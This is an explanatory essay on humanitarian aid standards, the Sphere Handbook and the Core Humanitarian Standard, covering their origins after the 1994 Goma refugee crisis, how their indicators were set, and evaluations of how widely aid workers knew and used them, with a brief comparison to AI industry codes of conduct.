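# Voluntary standards in humanitarian aid: what they changed, and what that suggests for AI codes of conduct

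## What are the humanitarian standards, and why did aid agencies write them?

Humanitarian standards are published commitments on how aid organisations should work in wars, earthquakes, famines and other emergencies. Agencies adopt them voluntarily. The two most important are the Sphere Handbook, which sets minimum levels of water, food, shelter and health care for people caught in a disaster, and the Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS), which sets out nine commitments on how an organisation should treat the people it serves. The first full edition of the Handbook came out in 2000 and the CHS in 2014. There are also many smaller schemes, on subjects ranging from staff management to advertising. *Humanitarianism Governed* counts at least one hundred international initiatives, in a field where thirty years earlier a code of conduct was "basically inconceivable".

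Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as charities and relief agencies, wrote most of these rules for themselves, in large part because a relief operation had gone badly under worldwide media coverage.

### Goma, July 1994

In April 1994 the Rwandan army and allied militias began to murder the country's Tutsi minority. Within three months genocide and civil war had killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people. When the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front won the war in July, large numbers of Rwandans fled, including many of the killers. From 14 to 18 July about 850,000 people crossed the border at or near Goma, a town in eastern Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Some 50,000 of them, roughly one in seventeen, died within a month from cholera, dysentery, dehydration and violence. The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London research institute, gives these figures in *The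 Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda* (1996), its summary of the main study of the relief effort.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had planned for 50,000 refugees and was not ready even for that many. At the end of June, two weeks before the influx, it had withdrawn the last of its emergency team from Goma. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) knew of 250,000 displaced people around one town on the Rwandan side, but its staff in Goma got on badly with UNHCR's, and the number apparently never reached the people doing the planning. The ODI team also found cases in which agencies skipped preparations that would have saved many lives, because donors would not pay for them or because the agencies assumed donors would not. Once the crisis was on television, donors gave a lot of money, but supplies arrived in the wrong order. Pumps were soon drawing water from Lake Kivu,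 but the tankers to carry it to Kibumba, a camp with no water of its own, took much longer to arrive.

Poor medical care caused some of the deaths. Cholera kills by dehydration, and nearly everyone who gets enough fluid in time survives. The Sphere Handbook later treated a fatality rate above 1% as unacceptable. Around Muganga camp, where most of the medical agencies were working, the rate reached 48% on the worst day, according to *Why treatment centres failed to prevent cholera deaths among Rwandan refugees*. Staff had little experience of severe cholera. They rehydrated patients too slowly, used oral fluids too little and chose the wrong intravenous fluids. A visiting team showed that correcting these faults improved patients' chances of survival, even in one of the worst centres.

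Agencies had shown earlier that year that they could run a competent relief operation. In late April almost 200,000 Rwandans crossed into Ngara, in Tanzania, where UNHCR coordinated the response closely and agencies avoided heavy loss of life. But Ngara took in fewer than a quarter as many people as Goma, and the ODI team thought many people would probably have died in Goma whatever anyone did.

### The evaluation and the threat of regulation

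In September 1994 the Danish government's aid agency proposed a joint evaluation by everyone involved in the response to the genocide in Rwanda. No evaluation on that scale had been done before. A steering committee of 38 donors, UN bodies, Red Cross organisations and NGO networks oversaw 52 researchers. The work cost $1.7 million, and the reports came out in March 1996. In the synthesis, *The International Response to Conflict and Genocide*, the consultant John Eriksson (1996) wrote that the essential failures were those of governments that did not act against the genocide and let humanitarian aid substitute for a policy. He called the relief operation effective on the whole, but added that better planning, coordination and preparedness "could have saved even more lives".

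That is an informed judgement, since there was no comparable case to set against Goma. The humanitarian study drew on more than 2,000 documents and on interviews with 480 officials and aid workers, compared with about 140 people who had received the aid. ODI's team also noted that the deaths better relief might have prevented were many times fewer than the deaths from genocide and war.

The evaluators found that many NGOs had done impressive work, but that a number had behaved in an "unprofessional and irresponsible manner" that may have cost lives. The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda's *Findings and Recommendations* says that voluntary adoption of codes and standards is preferable to edicts from outside, but that Rwanda had shown that relying on it alone would not be enough. It offers two options. NGO networks could police their own members, with donors reserving grants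 and tax privileges for agencies that had adopted the standards, and host governments doing the same with work permits and duty-free imports. Or official agencies and NGOs could together set up an international accreditation system. The team recommended accreditation.

The big agencies were under pressure to regulate themselves. The historian Glasman (2020), in *Humanitarianism and the Quantification of Human Needs*, reconstructs their position from the minutes and emails in Sphere's own archive. American funds for emergency aid fell by two thirds between 1994 and 1997, while the number of international NGOs rose from about 6,000 in 1990 to 26,000 in 1999. The relief effort in Goma had also embarrassed all of them. Some 500 journalists were there in July 1994, and at the end of the year a *New York Times* article reported that foreign medical volunteers did not know how to treat children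 with severe diarrhoea, and that one charity had shipped in 10,000 cases of Gatorade. Donors tightened their controls and, as Glasman reads it, signalled that governments would regulate the NGOs if the NGOs could not regulate themselves.

### How Sphere began

Nicholas Stockton ran emergency work at Oxfam, the British charity, and Peter Walker was in charge of disaster policy at the IFRC, the federation of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. In 1995 they had already decided that aid needed quality standards like those that are routine in manufacturing. In February 1996 they drafted a proposal under which agencies would register and show that they complied, the UN General Assembly would pass the standards, and governments would then write them into national law. Aid agencies did write the standards, but the registry was never set up and the General Assembly never voted on them.

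In an interview with Sphere, Walker dismissed as "folk history" the idea that the project was a reaction to the Rwanda evaluation. He said that he and Stockton had seen incompetent agencies cause deaths in the famines of the 1980s in Sudan and Ethiopia, and that they wanted to define what people in a crisis could expect from those who came to help. John Borton, who led the ODI study, agrees about the order of events. In Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda*, he wrote that Sphere began just before the evaluation, which then gave the project a push, partly by raising the prospect of regulation from outside. His account in Sphere's *20 years after Rwandan genocide* (2014) explains how this happened. His team submitted its draft, which included accreditation, in October 1995, and Walker and Stockton both sat on the steering committee that received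 it. The dates support Walker on where the idea came from and Borton on why so many agencies signed up to it so fast.

The agencies adopted only the parts of the evaluation they found acceptable. Margie Buchanan-Smith's 2003 study of Sphere's origins, as summarised by SSWM, an online library on water and sanitation, found that NGOs had evaded the more radical recommendations on accreditation and regulation. Borton came to regret this. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, he watched unqualified agencies land their planes at Port-au-Prince and set up programmes, as they had in Goma.

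The Sphere Project opened in Geneva in July 1997 as a joint programme of two alliances of large NGOs, one international and one American. It raised money before it wrote anything, and the American government's disaster office would not fund a project whose objectives said that victims were "entitled" to assistance. The drafters then sent chapters to hundreds of specialists. Many never replied, and one wrote back from South Sudan that he was in the middle of a cholera outbreak. A trial edition appeared in December 1998. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Sphere at the End of Phase II*, by 2000 the networks on the management committee represented almost 1,500 agencies, and twelve governments were funding the project, but only 18 NGOs had joined the pilot, which committed them to building the standards into their own policy and practice.

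Other groups were writing their own codes, including People In Aid, a British project whose code covered how agencies manage and support their staff. The evaluators had also wanted an independent body to take up complaints on behalf of people receiving aid. British NGOs tried out an ombudsman, which became the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership (HAP), with Stockton as its director.

| Year | Event |
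|---|---|
| 1994 | The Red Cross and a group of large NGOs publish their Code of Conduct |
| 1996 | People In Aid starts; its own code follows in 1997 |
| 1997 | The Sphere Project opens |
| 1998 | Sphere publishes a trial edition of its Handbook |
| 2000 | The first full edition appears; new ones follow in 2004, 2011 and 2018 |
| 2003 | HAP, a project since 2000, becomes a permanent international body |
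| 2014 | Launch of the Core Humanitarian Standard |
| 2015 | HAP and People In Aid merge into the CHS Alliance |
| 2024 | A revised CHS replaces the 2014 text |

### Principles, technical minimums and organisational commitments

The codes serve different purposes, and the 1994 Code of Conduct sets out principles. It originated before the crisis in Rwanda, when a Red Cross council asked in 1991 for a study of whether such a code was possible. IFRC's *Code of Conduct for the Movement and NGOs in Disaster Relief* lists the ten principles, including that aid follows need alone, that agencies should try not to act as instruments of government foreign policy, and that they answer both to the people they help and to those who fund them. The code is not operational by design. IFRC and ICRC's *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* does not cover how to calculate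 a food ration or set up a camp, and it leaves enforcement to the will of each signatory. An agency can sign today by filling in a form, and IFRC's *Code of Conduct registration* states, "We do not vet new signatories or monitor their compliance."

Sphere's standards are technical minimums. Walker, who had helped draft the 1994 Code, saw them as the next step, because agencies that had agreed how to behave then had to settle what to deliver. Under the trial edition, each person should get at least 15 litres of water and 2,100 kilocalories of food a day, and 250 grams of soap a month, with no more than 20 people to a toilet. An aid worker can check these amounts in a camp with simple tools.

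The CHS is a set of organisational commitments. They are mostly about how an agency runs itself, and they set no quantities of water or food. One commitment is that people affected by a crisis can complain safely and that the organisation deals with their complaints. To check this, somebody has to examine the agency's procedures and staff, and ask the people it serves whether they know how to complain. According to CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 491 organisations have endorsed the CHS, and 12 donors require or formally request its use.

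### Terms for the evidence

A code is a published set of commitments that organisations in one sector agree to follow. Within a code, a standard is a general statement, usually in words, of what must be achieved, and an indicator is a measurable sign that somebody has achieved it. For example, one Sphere standard is that everyone has safe and equitable access to enough water, and one of its indicators is fifteen litres a day. Walker worries that the project never emphasised this difference enough, because a worker who mistakes the number for the goal will hand out the same thing everywhere.

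A claim that a code "worked" can refer to uptake, organisational change or outcomes. Uptake means that people know a standard and use it, as when the engineer knows the 15-litre figure and designs the water system to provide it. Organisational change means that an agency's policies and procedures move closer to the standard, as when it starts to budget for that quantity in every operation and to report when it falls short. Outcomes are what happens to the people in the camp, such as whether fewer children die of diarrhoea. Each can occur without the next. The 491 endorsements are evidence of uptake at most, since an organisation can endorse a standard and carry on as before.

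Meeting an indicator doesn't prove a good outcome either. According to an ODI paper on measuring the health impact of aid, the 2004 Sphere guidelines had 34 indicators for shelter, none with health data showing that the task would make anyone healthier. Specialists wrote them as prompts and expected good results if workers remembered them all. The measures that are easiest to collect also tend to be the least informative about health. At one clinic in the Republic of Congo, attendance followed the drug supply, rising from zero to over 200 patients a month after a delivery and then falling as the drugs ran out.

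Attribution comes last, which means showing that the standard, and not something else, caused a change. The ODI paper sets three tests for such a claim: the cause came before the effect, there is a plausible biological route between them, and no other explanation is more plausible. The evidence for a health programme that the International Rescue Committee ran in one zone of eastern Congo comes close to passing them. Monthly deaths fell from 4.9 to 2.8 per thousand people within a year, clinic visits more than doubled, and over roughly the same period mortality in the surrounding provinces rose slightly. It is hard to show the same for a handbook that agencies all over the world started using at the same time, in years when training, funding and medical practice were also changing. Walker himself says that no one can point to a big change in the system and credit Sphere with it.

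Companies that build AI have also signed broad principles on matters such as safety and transparency, and industry codes now try to turn those principles into requirements that an outsider could check. Aid agencies tried to do the same a generation earlier, and evaluators studied the results. The agencies' experience is long enough to help distinguish codes that change what people do from codes that people only sign. It also helps explain where codes come from. Sphere's founders were thinking about standards before anyone threatened the sector, but other agencies joined them only when accreditation became a prospect. Once that prospect receded, the registry and the compliance checks disappeared too.

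## How does a general right become a measurable requirement?

Sphere had no registry and nobody checked compliance, so it depended entirely on its text. An engineer arriving in a camp had to be able to use that text to start from a right and work out how many taps to install.

### From the right to the tap

The current edition of the Handbook (Sphere, 2018) starts from the belief that everyone hit by a crisis has a right to live with dignity, which entitles them to help. Nobody can measure that right as it stands, so the Handbook breaks it into standards, each with key actions, key indicators and guidance notes.

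Sphere's *Water Supply, Sanitation and Hygiene Promotion* (2018) contains 14 standards. The standard on water quantity is that people have "equitable and affordable access to a sufficient quantity of safe water" for drinking and household use, but "sufficient" is hard to define. The key actions are practical steps towards meeting the standard: finding the best water sources for the season, working out how much water people need and what system can deliver it, and draining the places where people collect water and wash. These are suggestions, and staff choose the ones that suit the situation.

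Most of the numbers are in the indicators. Each person should have at least 15 litres of water a day. Every household should be within 500 metres of a water point, queue for less than half an hour and spend no more than 5% of its income on water. Up to 250 people may share a tap. Some indicators have no target number, such as the share of households that know where and when they will next get water.

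Sphere's limit of 250 people per tap roughly matches its figure of 15 litres per person per day. A tap that gives 7.5 litres a minute for eight hours a day delivers 3,600 litres, or 14.4 litres each for 250 people. The same calculation gives about 16 litres each for 500 people sharing a hand pump and exactly 15 for 400 people sharing an open well. If the water runs for only four hours, everyone gets half as much, but the camp still meets the indicator for taps. Sphere warns that these figures don't guarantee the quantity of water or fair access to it.

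Sphere explains in its guidance notes when agencies may change the 15-litre figure. A person needs 2.5 to 3 litres for drinking and food, 2 to 6 for hygiene and 3 to 6 for basic cooking, a total of 7.5 to 15 litres. In the acute phase of a drought, 7.5 litres may be enough for a short time. In a city in a middle-income country, 50 may be the minimum for health and dignity. Fifteen is also too low for people who may be displaced for many years. Sphere also advises staff to ask households how much water they actually use, because dividing the water trucked in by the number of people in the camp is not enough.

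| Part | For water quantity | Fixed or adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Life with dignity | Fixed |
| Standard | Enough safe water, affordable and fairly shared | Fixed |
| Key actions | Find sources, plan the system, drain the water points | Suggestions |
| Indicators | Litres, metres, minutes, people per tap | Can change with the place and the phase of the crisis |
| Guidance notes | When 7.5, 15 or 50 litres is appropriate | Advice on how to adapt |

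An agency that wants to go below a minimum is supposed to agree the change with others, report the shortfall widely, assess the harm and try to limit it, and use the shortfall to press for more help. Sphere therefore lets agencies go below its minimums and asks them to explain this publicly, but it has nobody to make sure that they do.

Sphere defines a target, such as vaccinating 95% of children against measles, as the minimum below which a standard is not met. An organisation can still conform to Sphere without meeting every indicator, since fighting or lack of access may make some of them impossible. Conformity depends on how the agency behaves, and the targets describe the conditions people live in. An agency that supplies eight litres of water per person per day, publicly admits the shortfall and pushes for more can conform to Sphere even though the camp falls below the water standard.

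### How the drafters settled the numbers

Sphere includes a minimum quantity only where the sector agrees on one. Glasman used emails in the project's archive to work out what counted as agreement among the drafters of the first edition. The managers circulated drafts, dealt with objections, and treated a point as settled, without a vote, once nobody was still openly objecting to it. The sociologist Philippe Urfalino calls this "decision by apparent consensus", and it works even when some people still disagree but no longer say so.

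For water, one expert proposed two or three litres a day, counting only what people drink. Another proposed 20, which included cooking and bathing. A third, who thought many countries could never reach 20, suggested 15 because he had found that half the countries could supply more than that and half could not. He wanted a level that would make agencies try harder and that they had a realistic chance of reaching, which is different from the level below which people fall ill.

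The figure for the food ration was chosen in the same way. Experts offered 1,900, 2,070 and 2,300 kilocalories, the ICRC recommended 2,400, and the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, recommended 2,100. The chapter's manager took the World Food Programme's figure and noted that it was a theoretical average for a sedentary population with a normal mix of ages and sexes in a place warmer than 20°C. People who do physical work or live in colder places need more.

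Cost was also a concern. One expert thought it would be wonderful to guarantee every household containers for 40 litres of water, but doubted that donors would pay for them. Others proposed higher standards for industrialised countries. A representative of an American NGO replied that nobody could defend that politically, and the drafters kept a single set. The first edition also used a single death rate to define an emergency everywhere: more than one death per 10,000 people a day. One critic pointed out that this was roughly double the normal rate in African countries at risk of refugee crises, and so could not apply worldwide.

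Much of what the experts proposed was left out of the Handbook. Glasman lists education, the environment, psychological care, tracing the families of lost children and protection from physical violence, along with indicators of whether aid respected people's dignity or gave them a say. Condoms were included, with a footnote recording that Caritas, the Catholic aid network, did not endorse distributing them. Leaving out physical protection was serious because a camp could have met every indicator for water and latrines while militia leaders murdered their opponents and diverted food to their relatives and allies, as they did in the camps around Goma. Protection from violence is harder to turn into a quantity that an aid agency can deliver, which may be part of why it was left out. The 2011 edition added a chapter of Protection Principles, according to Scoop's *New Zealand launch of the Sphere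 Handbook 2011 edition*. In the current Handbook these principles have guidance notes but no key indicators.

Glasman writes in *Are humanitarian standards scientific* that the consensus came first and the indicators second. He doesn't think the numbers are arbitrary, because the experts cited research throughout, but they also argued from what donors would fund and what their own organisations already recommended. His evidence explains how 15 litres got into the book, but judging whether it is a good number takes health data.

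### What research lay behind the 2011 indicators

Frison, Smith and Blanchet, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, looked for that data while Sphere was preparing its 2018 edition. Their paper, *Does the Humanitarian Sector Use Evidence-informed Standards* (2018), examined the 2011 chapters on water and sanitation, food and nutrition, and health, except the part on health systems. Together these had 48 standards and 159 indicators.

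They first checked each indicator against SMART, a common management checklist: specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. Only two of the 159 indicators gave any idea of when to measure, and both were about vaccination. The team then dropped the time criterion, and 97 indicators met the other four, some only with help from the guidance notes. Indicators with wording such as "all users" or "at all times" were unrealistic, because hardly any relief operation can meet them.

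Next they looked for research on the indicators in one existing collection, their own school's 2015 review of studies published since 1980 on health programmes in humanitarian crises. They counted an indicator as having some support if a study in the review was relevant to it. They did not trace each indicator back to whatever its drafters had relied on, and they concluded that nobody could do so from the Handbook as it stood.

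| Chapter (2011) | Indicators | Passed the checklist without "time-bound" | Studies in the review | Studies that matched | Indicators with some support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 58 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Food and nutrition | 63 | 36 | 77 | 8 | 7 |
| Health | 38 | 31 | 236 | 21 | 4 |
| Total | 159 | 97 | 319 | 33 | 14 |

The support for those 14 was partial. One study linked handing out buckets to less diarrhoea, but it did not specify how many buckets or what size. The vaccination studies showed that vaccination benefits children, but not what share of children a campaign has to reach. In cases like these, the research supports the activity but not the specific number. Of the 33 studies, 23 found a statistical link between a programme and people's health, and the other ten reported a change in health without testing for a statistical link.

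More than fourteen of the indicators probably have evidence behind them. The review covered only published, quantitative research from crises in low- and middle-income countries, so it missed what public health had learned in ordinary conditions, which was the source of some indicators. It did not cover food security either. In *Up to standard*, the transcript of a 2017 webinar by ALNAP, a learning network for aid agencies, Frison explained why the team used this review. They had worked on it in 2015, time was short, and it was the easiest source to use. She added that they had found gaps, but no studies that contradicted an indicator.

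An earlier search had similar results, though. Frison and colleagues cite a 2009 report on the published evidence behind the 346 indicators in the 2004 edition. Data supported 55 of them, and 224 were not quantifiable. The 34 shelter indicators with no health data behind them were also in that edition. Neither search was complete, but together they make it unlikely that most Sphere indicators rest on published health research.

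Frison and her colleagues wanted fewer indicators because a usable indicator takes work to define. Somebody has to decide whom to count, what to divide by and how to collect the figures. "Litres per person", for example, could mean the water an agency delivered divided by the camp's population, or the amount families say they used. In 2011 a project at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose 50 priority Sphere indicators and wrote such a definition for each, but the project was later discontinued. Frison's team recommended returning to that approach, with a small core of well-defined indicators, each labelled as based on research, expert agreement or common sense. The team also recommended that anything nobody could measure become a principle.

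### Prompts or rules

Sphere responds that the research team used the wrong idea of evidence. Aninia Nadig, who worked on the revision for Sphere, argued at the ALNAP webinar that expert opinion and field workers' experience count as evidence alongside controlled studies. She said a new standard may begin as a best educated guess, which later editions confirm or correct. On this view, an indicator is a prompt for experienced practitioners. This is reasonable for much of the Handbook. Nobody needs a trial to justify a lock on a toilet door, and leaving the lock off a checklist for lack of a study would make the checklist worse.

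But the defence only works if readers treat the indicators as prompts, and there are signs that many do not. Frison and colleagues report that Van Dyke and Waldman, who evaluated Sphere for Columbia University in 2004, said it needed to clarify the difference between standards and indicators. Sphere's training page *Standard Requirements* calls 15 litres a day "the Sphere minimum standard for water quantity", but in the Handbook that figure is an indicator. Someone who relies on the training page can truck 15 litres per person a day into a camp and think they have met the standard, even if half the families can't get to the tap.

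Treating a number as the rule can also lead people to do nothing. Jude Harvie, who co-wrote the 2018 health chapter, told the webinar that field staff kept asking in consultations whether they should run a programme at all if they couldn't reach the percentage a study had shown it should.

The 2018 edition was partly an attempt to fix this. Nadig said that a number inside an indicator gives the impression that agencies must strive for exactly that number. In an earlier edition, Sphere's *Water supply standard 1* had the figure in the indicator itself, which said that average use in any household "is at least 15 litres per person per day". The 2018 indicator is the average volume of water that households use for drinking and hygiene. Underneath, it gives 15 litres as a minimum, followed by an instruction to determine the quantity from the context and the phase of the response. Surveys of users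 could show whether this small change of layout affected anyone's behaviour.

Other parts of the criticism had less effect. Sphere had told the water chapter's two authors to keep it slim, but one of them, Kit Dyer, admitted to the webinar that they "kind of ignored that", and the chapter went from 13 standards to 14. The eight indicators for water quantity still don't specify when to take the measurement. The guidance note's justification for 15 litres a day is that it is "established practice", which is true but falls far short of the labelled sources that Frison's team had asked for. Nadig did promise a public store of the evidence behind the new edition and a record of the authors' decisions.

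### Requirements of conduct

Aid agencies were much less willing to write standards for themselves. Sphere's first draft had a chapter on organisational good practice, and one of its indicators called for a balance of women and men in senior management. A commentator replied that most agencies were very far from this and that the five most senior managers of Oxfam UK and Ireland were all middle-aged white men. The drafters cut the whole chapter as "too culturally specific". Glasman finds it odd that they saw cultural differences among NGOs as an obstacle to a universal standard, but not cultural differences among the people receiving aid.

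The Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS) of 2014 fills much of that gap. Like Sphere, it puts specific requirements under general statements, but its requirements apply to the organisation. The fifth of its nine commitments is that people have "access to safe and responsive mechanisms to handle complaints". Each commitment has key actions, mostly for staff running programmes, and organisational responsibilities, which concern policies and systems, such as a written procedure for handling complaints. Auditors score the 36 key actions and 26 responsibilities as 62 indicators.

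It is easier to hold one organisation responsible for its conduct than for the amount of water people receive. If a camp gets nine litres per person a day, the cause may be a closed road, a late payment from a donor or another agency that never arrived, and Sphere allows for all of these. A closed road does not explain why an agency has no complaints procedure. The CHS is therefore a better basis for judging a single agency, which is one reason certification developed around it and not around the quantities in the Handbook. But the CHS is a less direct measure of results. An auditor could score an agency highly for its complaints procedure in a camp where people don't have enough water. Auditing against the CHS also takes more judgement, since a finding that an agency is "responsive" depends on whom the auditor asks.

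Since 2018 the Sphere Handbook has included the CHS as a foundation chapter, so a water engineer is supposed to use it along with the water chapter. That chapter refers to the CHS on points such as how to collect feedback on whether the taps are in the right place.

The 2024 revision of the CHS kept the number of commitments at nine but rearranged them. It merged the commitments on aid that fits people's needs and aid that arrives in time, and moved people's rights and their part in decisions from fourth place to first. Avoiding harm, which had shared a commitment with resilience, became a separate commitment that now covers harm to the environment as well as to people. The revision also replaced the separate lists of key actions and organisational responsibilities with a single list of requirements under each commitment. Scores on the old 62 indicators therefore do not match scores under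 the new text one for one, which makes it harder to track an agency's progress across the change.

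## Did aid workers know and use the standards?

In 2002 Sphere's management committee asked Columbia University's school of public health to find out whether the Handbook had made a difference. Marci Van Dyke and Ronald Waldman led the work from September 2002 to September 2003, with colleagues from Makerere University in Uganda and funding from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation. They had hoped to measure the effect on the quality of aid but could not. They were able to establish how many aid workers knew the standards and what they did with them. *The Sphere Project Evaluation Report* (Van Dyke and Waldman, 2004) gives the counts in enough detail for readers to check them.

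### How the evaluation worked

The team read 283 documents and interviewed 84 people, including NGO staff, donors, UN officials, government representatives and some of Sphere's founders. It also ran a survey and did case studies in Tanzania and Angola.

For the survey, the team sent more than 750 individual e-mails to over 160 NGOs and advertised on mailing lists, including Sphere's own. The questionnaire was available in English, French and Spanish, online and on paper. In all, 581 people from more than 90 countries and almost 200 agencies completed it, 73% of them online and 89% in English. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

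Respondents chose whether to take part, and someone who had never heard of Sphere had little reason to fill in a long form about it. The team urged such people to reply anyway, and 98 did. *The Sphere Project*, Waldman's slides on the evaluation, also shows that at least 140 of the 581 respondents, about a quarter, worked for Oxfam, CARE, Save the Children, the Lutheran World Federation or the IFRC, all of which had helped to run Sphere from the start. The survey figures therefore overstate how familiar the sector was with Sphere.

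The case studies are a rough check on the survey, in which 83% of respondents had heard of Sphere. In May 2003 the team visited five refugee camps in Tanzania, and in July it interviewed people in three Angolan cities. Among the aid staff interviewed face to face, 27 of 43 in Tanzania (63%) and 23 of 44 in Angola (52%) had heard of Sphere. Even these shares are probably high for the sector as a whole, because the team chose its sites partly because an agency there was piloting Sphere.

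Sphere was also rewriting the technical chapters of the Handbook during the evaluation, for reasons the evaluators found "not entirely clear", so their findings came too late to have much effect on the 2004 edition.

### Who used the Handbook, and for what

The detailed questions about use went only to the 434 respondents who said they had at least a basic understanding of Sphere. Of these, 42 (9.7%) did not use it. Van Dyke and Waldman describe this as the share of everyone who had heard of Sphere, but that leaves out 49 people who had heard of it and understood little. At most 392 of the 581 people in the whole sample, about two thirds, both understood Sphere and used it. That is still a lot for a voluntary text less than five years old, even after allowing generously for self-selection.

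Of the 434, 48.4% had used the Handbook to write proposals to donors and 55.5% to evaluate programmes. Others used it to assess needs, set levels of service or prepare for disasters, and some used it in long-term development work, though it was not designed for that. About three quarters of those who had worked in water and sanitation, nutrition or shelter had applied Sphere there, compared with 59% in health. Many people considered the health chapter the weakest in the first edition.

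Of the survey's respondents, 62.0% said Sphere had changed how they designed programmes. Another 22.4% said they had changed nothing, or had changed for other reasons. The comments describe modest, practical changes. A Canadian NGO worker went back to the manual for every new proposal or report to check that nothing important was missing, and had never had a single source for that before. A Kenyan NGO worker found that programmes designed around the agreed minimum were easier for donors to fund. These are self-reports about planning, and people answering a survey about Sphere may well credit it with habits that came from a donor's form or a good manager. Respondents' mostly favourable opinions on whether aid got better are weaker evidence still.

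About 72% of the 434 respondents had first heard of Sphere from an employer, and 66% had attended a coordination meeting where someone encouraged agencies to follow it. The founders struggled to find a publisher for the Handbook before Oxfam agreed to take it, and the English version became Oxfam's best-selling title. By July 2003 the Handbook had sold 29,260 copies in five languages. Government disaster agencies in the Philippines and, to some extent, Angola drew on it for their own policies.

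Van Dyke and Waldman also reproduce a 2002 study of 44 NGOs that worked with the European Commission's humanitarian office. Sphere ranked fourth of the 18 quality tools in use, behind two general planning methods and the Red Cross and NGO Code of Conduct. But an organisation can report using a tool that much of its staff doesn't know about. John Mitchell, who coordinated ALNAP, wrote in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian Exchange* (2003) that evaluations suggested a significant proportion of field workers had still not heard of the Code of Conduct after ten years of promotion.

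### Offices and project sites

The same thing had happened with Sphere. Staff farther from headquarters knew less about it, and local staff knew less than their foreign colleagues.

| Source | Group | Knew Sphere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Headquarters, regional and country offices | 275 of 339 | 81.1% |
| Survey | Project sites | 80 of 122 | 65.6% |
| Tanzania | International staff | 14 of 19 | 73.7% |
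| Tanzania | National staff | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Angola | International staff | 17 of 28 | 60.7% |
| Angola | National staff | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Angola | International NGOs | 20 of 38 | 52.6% |
| Angola | Local NGOs | 2 of 8 | 25.0% |

In the survey rows, "knew" means a basic or good understanding. In the case studies it means only that the person had heard of Sphere, so the two sets of rows are not comparable.

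Chance alone would produce a gap this large between offices and project sites less than one time in 1,000, according to a standard significance test on these counts. The true gap may be wider, because staff at remote sites could answer more easily with a good internet connection, and those without one were probably the least likely to have come across the Handbook.

The gap between international and national staff is less certain. Van Dyke and Waldman call it statistically significant in both countries, but the same test on their numbers gives p-values of about 0.19 for Tanzania and 0.14 for Angola. With samples this small, differences of that size turn up by chance fairly often. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, because it is the same in both countries and consistent with earlier accounts. One author wrote of southern Sudan in 1998 and 1999 that head office staff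 generally knew of the standards and front-line staff did not. According to an account of Oxfam's work in West Africa, many Liberian, Mauritanian and Senegalese staff and partners did not know their office had a copy of the manual.

Part of the explanation is where the Handbooks were kept. In the survey, 88% of the 434 respondents said that their office had one. In Tanzania and Angola, the evaluators saw copies in the largest cities, Dar es Salaam and Luanda, but none at project sites. One NGO had sent several employees from a project site on a Sphere course but still had no copy there. Its representative said that this limited how much of the training he could put into practice.

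### The water manager in Angola

In an interview in Angola, an Angolan who managed a water project for a large international NGO recited Sphere's water and sanitation indicators to the evaluators, though he had never heard of Sphere. This makes it harder to say what counts as knowing a standard.

He had learned the numbers as his programme's objectives. Other local staff also gave figures from the Handbook when asked what their programmes were for. An international NGO worker in Angola explained that donors and international partners told local NGOs what they expected of them, so a local NGO might be following Sphere without knowing it. Survey questions about Sphere would have missed these people, so the figures for knowledge understate the use of the Handbook's content.

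Whether this counts as a success depends on how the numbers are meant to be used. The figure of 15 litres a day is an indicator that staff may adapt, and a manager who has only the number has no way of knowing that. If it were a fixed rule, the number would be enough, just as an electrician can wire a house to code without knowing who wrote the code. Elsewhere in Angola, the evaluators found aid workers trying to draw the full Sphere minimum from wells they had dug close to a river, although people could have washed themselves and their clothes in the river. A donor told the evaluators about proposals in which applicants had written "see Sphere indicators" where they should have set out the results they expected.

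People who knew Sphere well by name often did not know the reasoning behind it either. The evaluators asked respondents to describe the project and its purpose in their own words. Of 403 answers, 57 (14%) contained the word "rights" or its French or Spanish equivalent, although the founders had based the whole Handbook on a right to assistance. Most of the others described a useful technical manual. Several donors told the evaluators that they preferred it that way because they could not afford to treat shelter, for example, as a right.

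Training did help aid workers understand the standards. Many who had taken a course told the team that they "finally get it", meaning the rights behind the standards rather than quantities such as litres of water. But the courses had room for very few people. Sphere had sold nearly 30,000 books, but had run only seven courses for trainers, with 191 places for more than 450 applicants, and supported 30 workshops for about 1,200 managers. Aid workers also change jobs often, so agencies have to keep training new people to maintain the same level of knowledge. Van Dyke and Waldman recommended distance learning and, as perhaps the better solution, a Handbook that explained its principles clearly enough for readers who had not taken a course.

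### The pilot agencies

Sphere had tried to reach whole organisations, not just individual readers, through a pilot with 18 NGOs. Sean Lowrie, Sphere's training manager, wrote for Humanitarian Practice Network in 2000 that these agencies had "in effect signed up" by promising to integrate Sphere into their operations, though the project office had no interest in monitoring them. He also thought it was too early to ask about impact, because a large part of the humanitarian system first had to know the Handbook and how to use it properly. The pilot group had 20 members from 2001, according to The Communication Initiative's *Sphere Project*, a profile of the scheme.

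Inside agencies, the evaluation mainly records changes in policy, training and hiring. Oxfam reorganised its work around five broad aims and tied one of them, the right to life and security, directly to the use of Sphere. Its West African programme had been holding workshops on the charter and the standards since mid-1999. Many people who had taken the course for trainers set up Sphere courses in their own agencies. A human resources manager at an international NGO in London asked job candidates in a first interview what they knew about Sphere.

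An NGO worker in South Africa, whose agency was one of the pilots, told the evaluators that Sphere had helped the agency understand quality standards better, but that the agency had not collected any direct evidence of an effect on its work. The worker expected the same was true of the other pilots.

Systematic use in the field came more slowly. The pilot agencies made their promises as whole organisations, but use at a project site depended on whether there was a copy of the handbook, whether anyone had told the local staff where their targets came from, and whether there was money to meet them. Of the 434 respondents, 236 had at some time tried and failed to reach a Sphere standard or indicator, and 152 of those gave lack of funds as a reason. Some saw little point in working with a minimum they could not reach, but more valued it as something to aim for.

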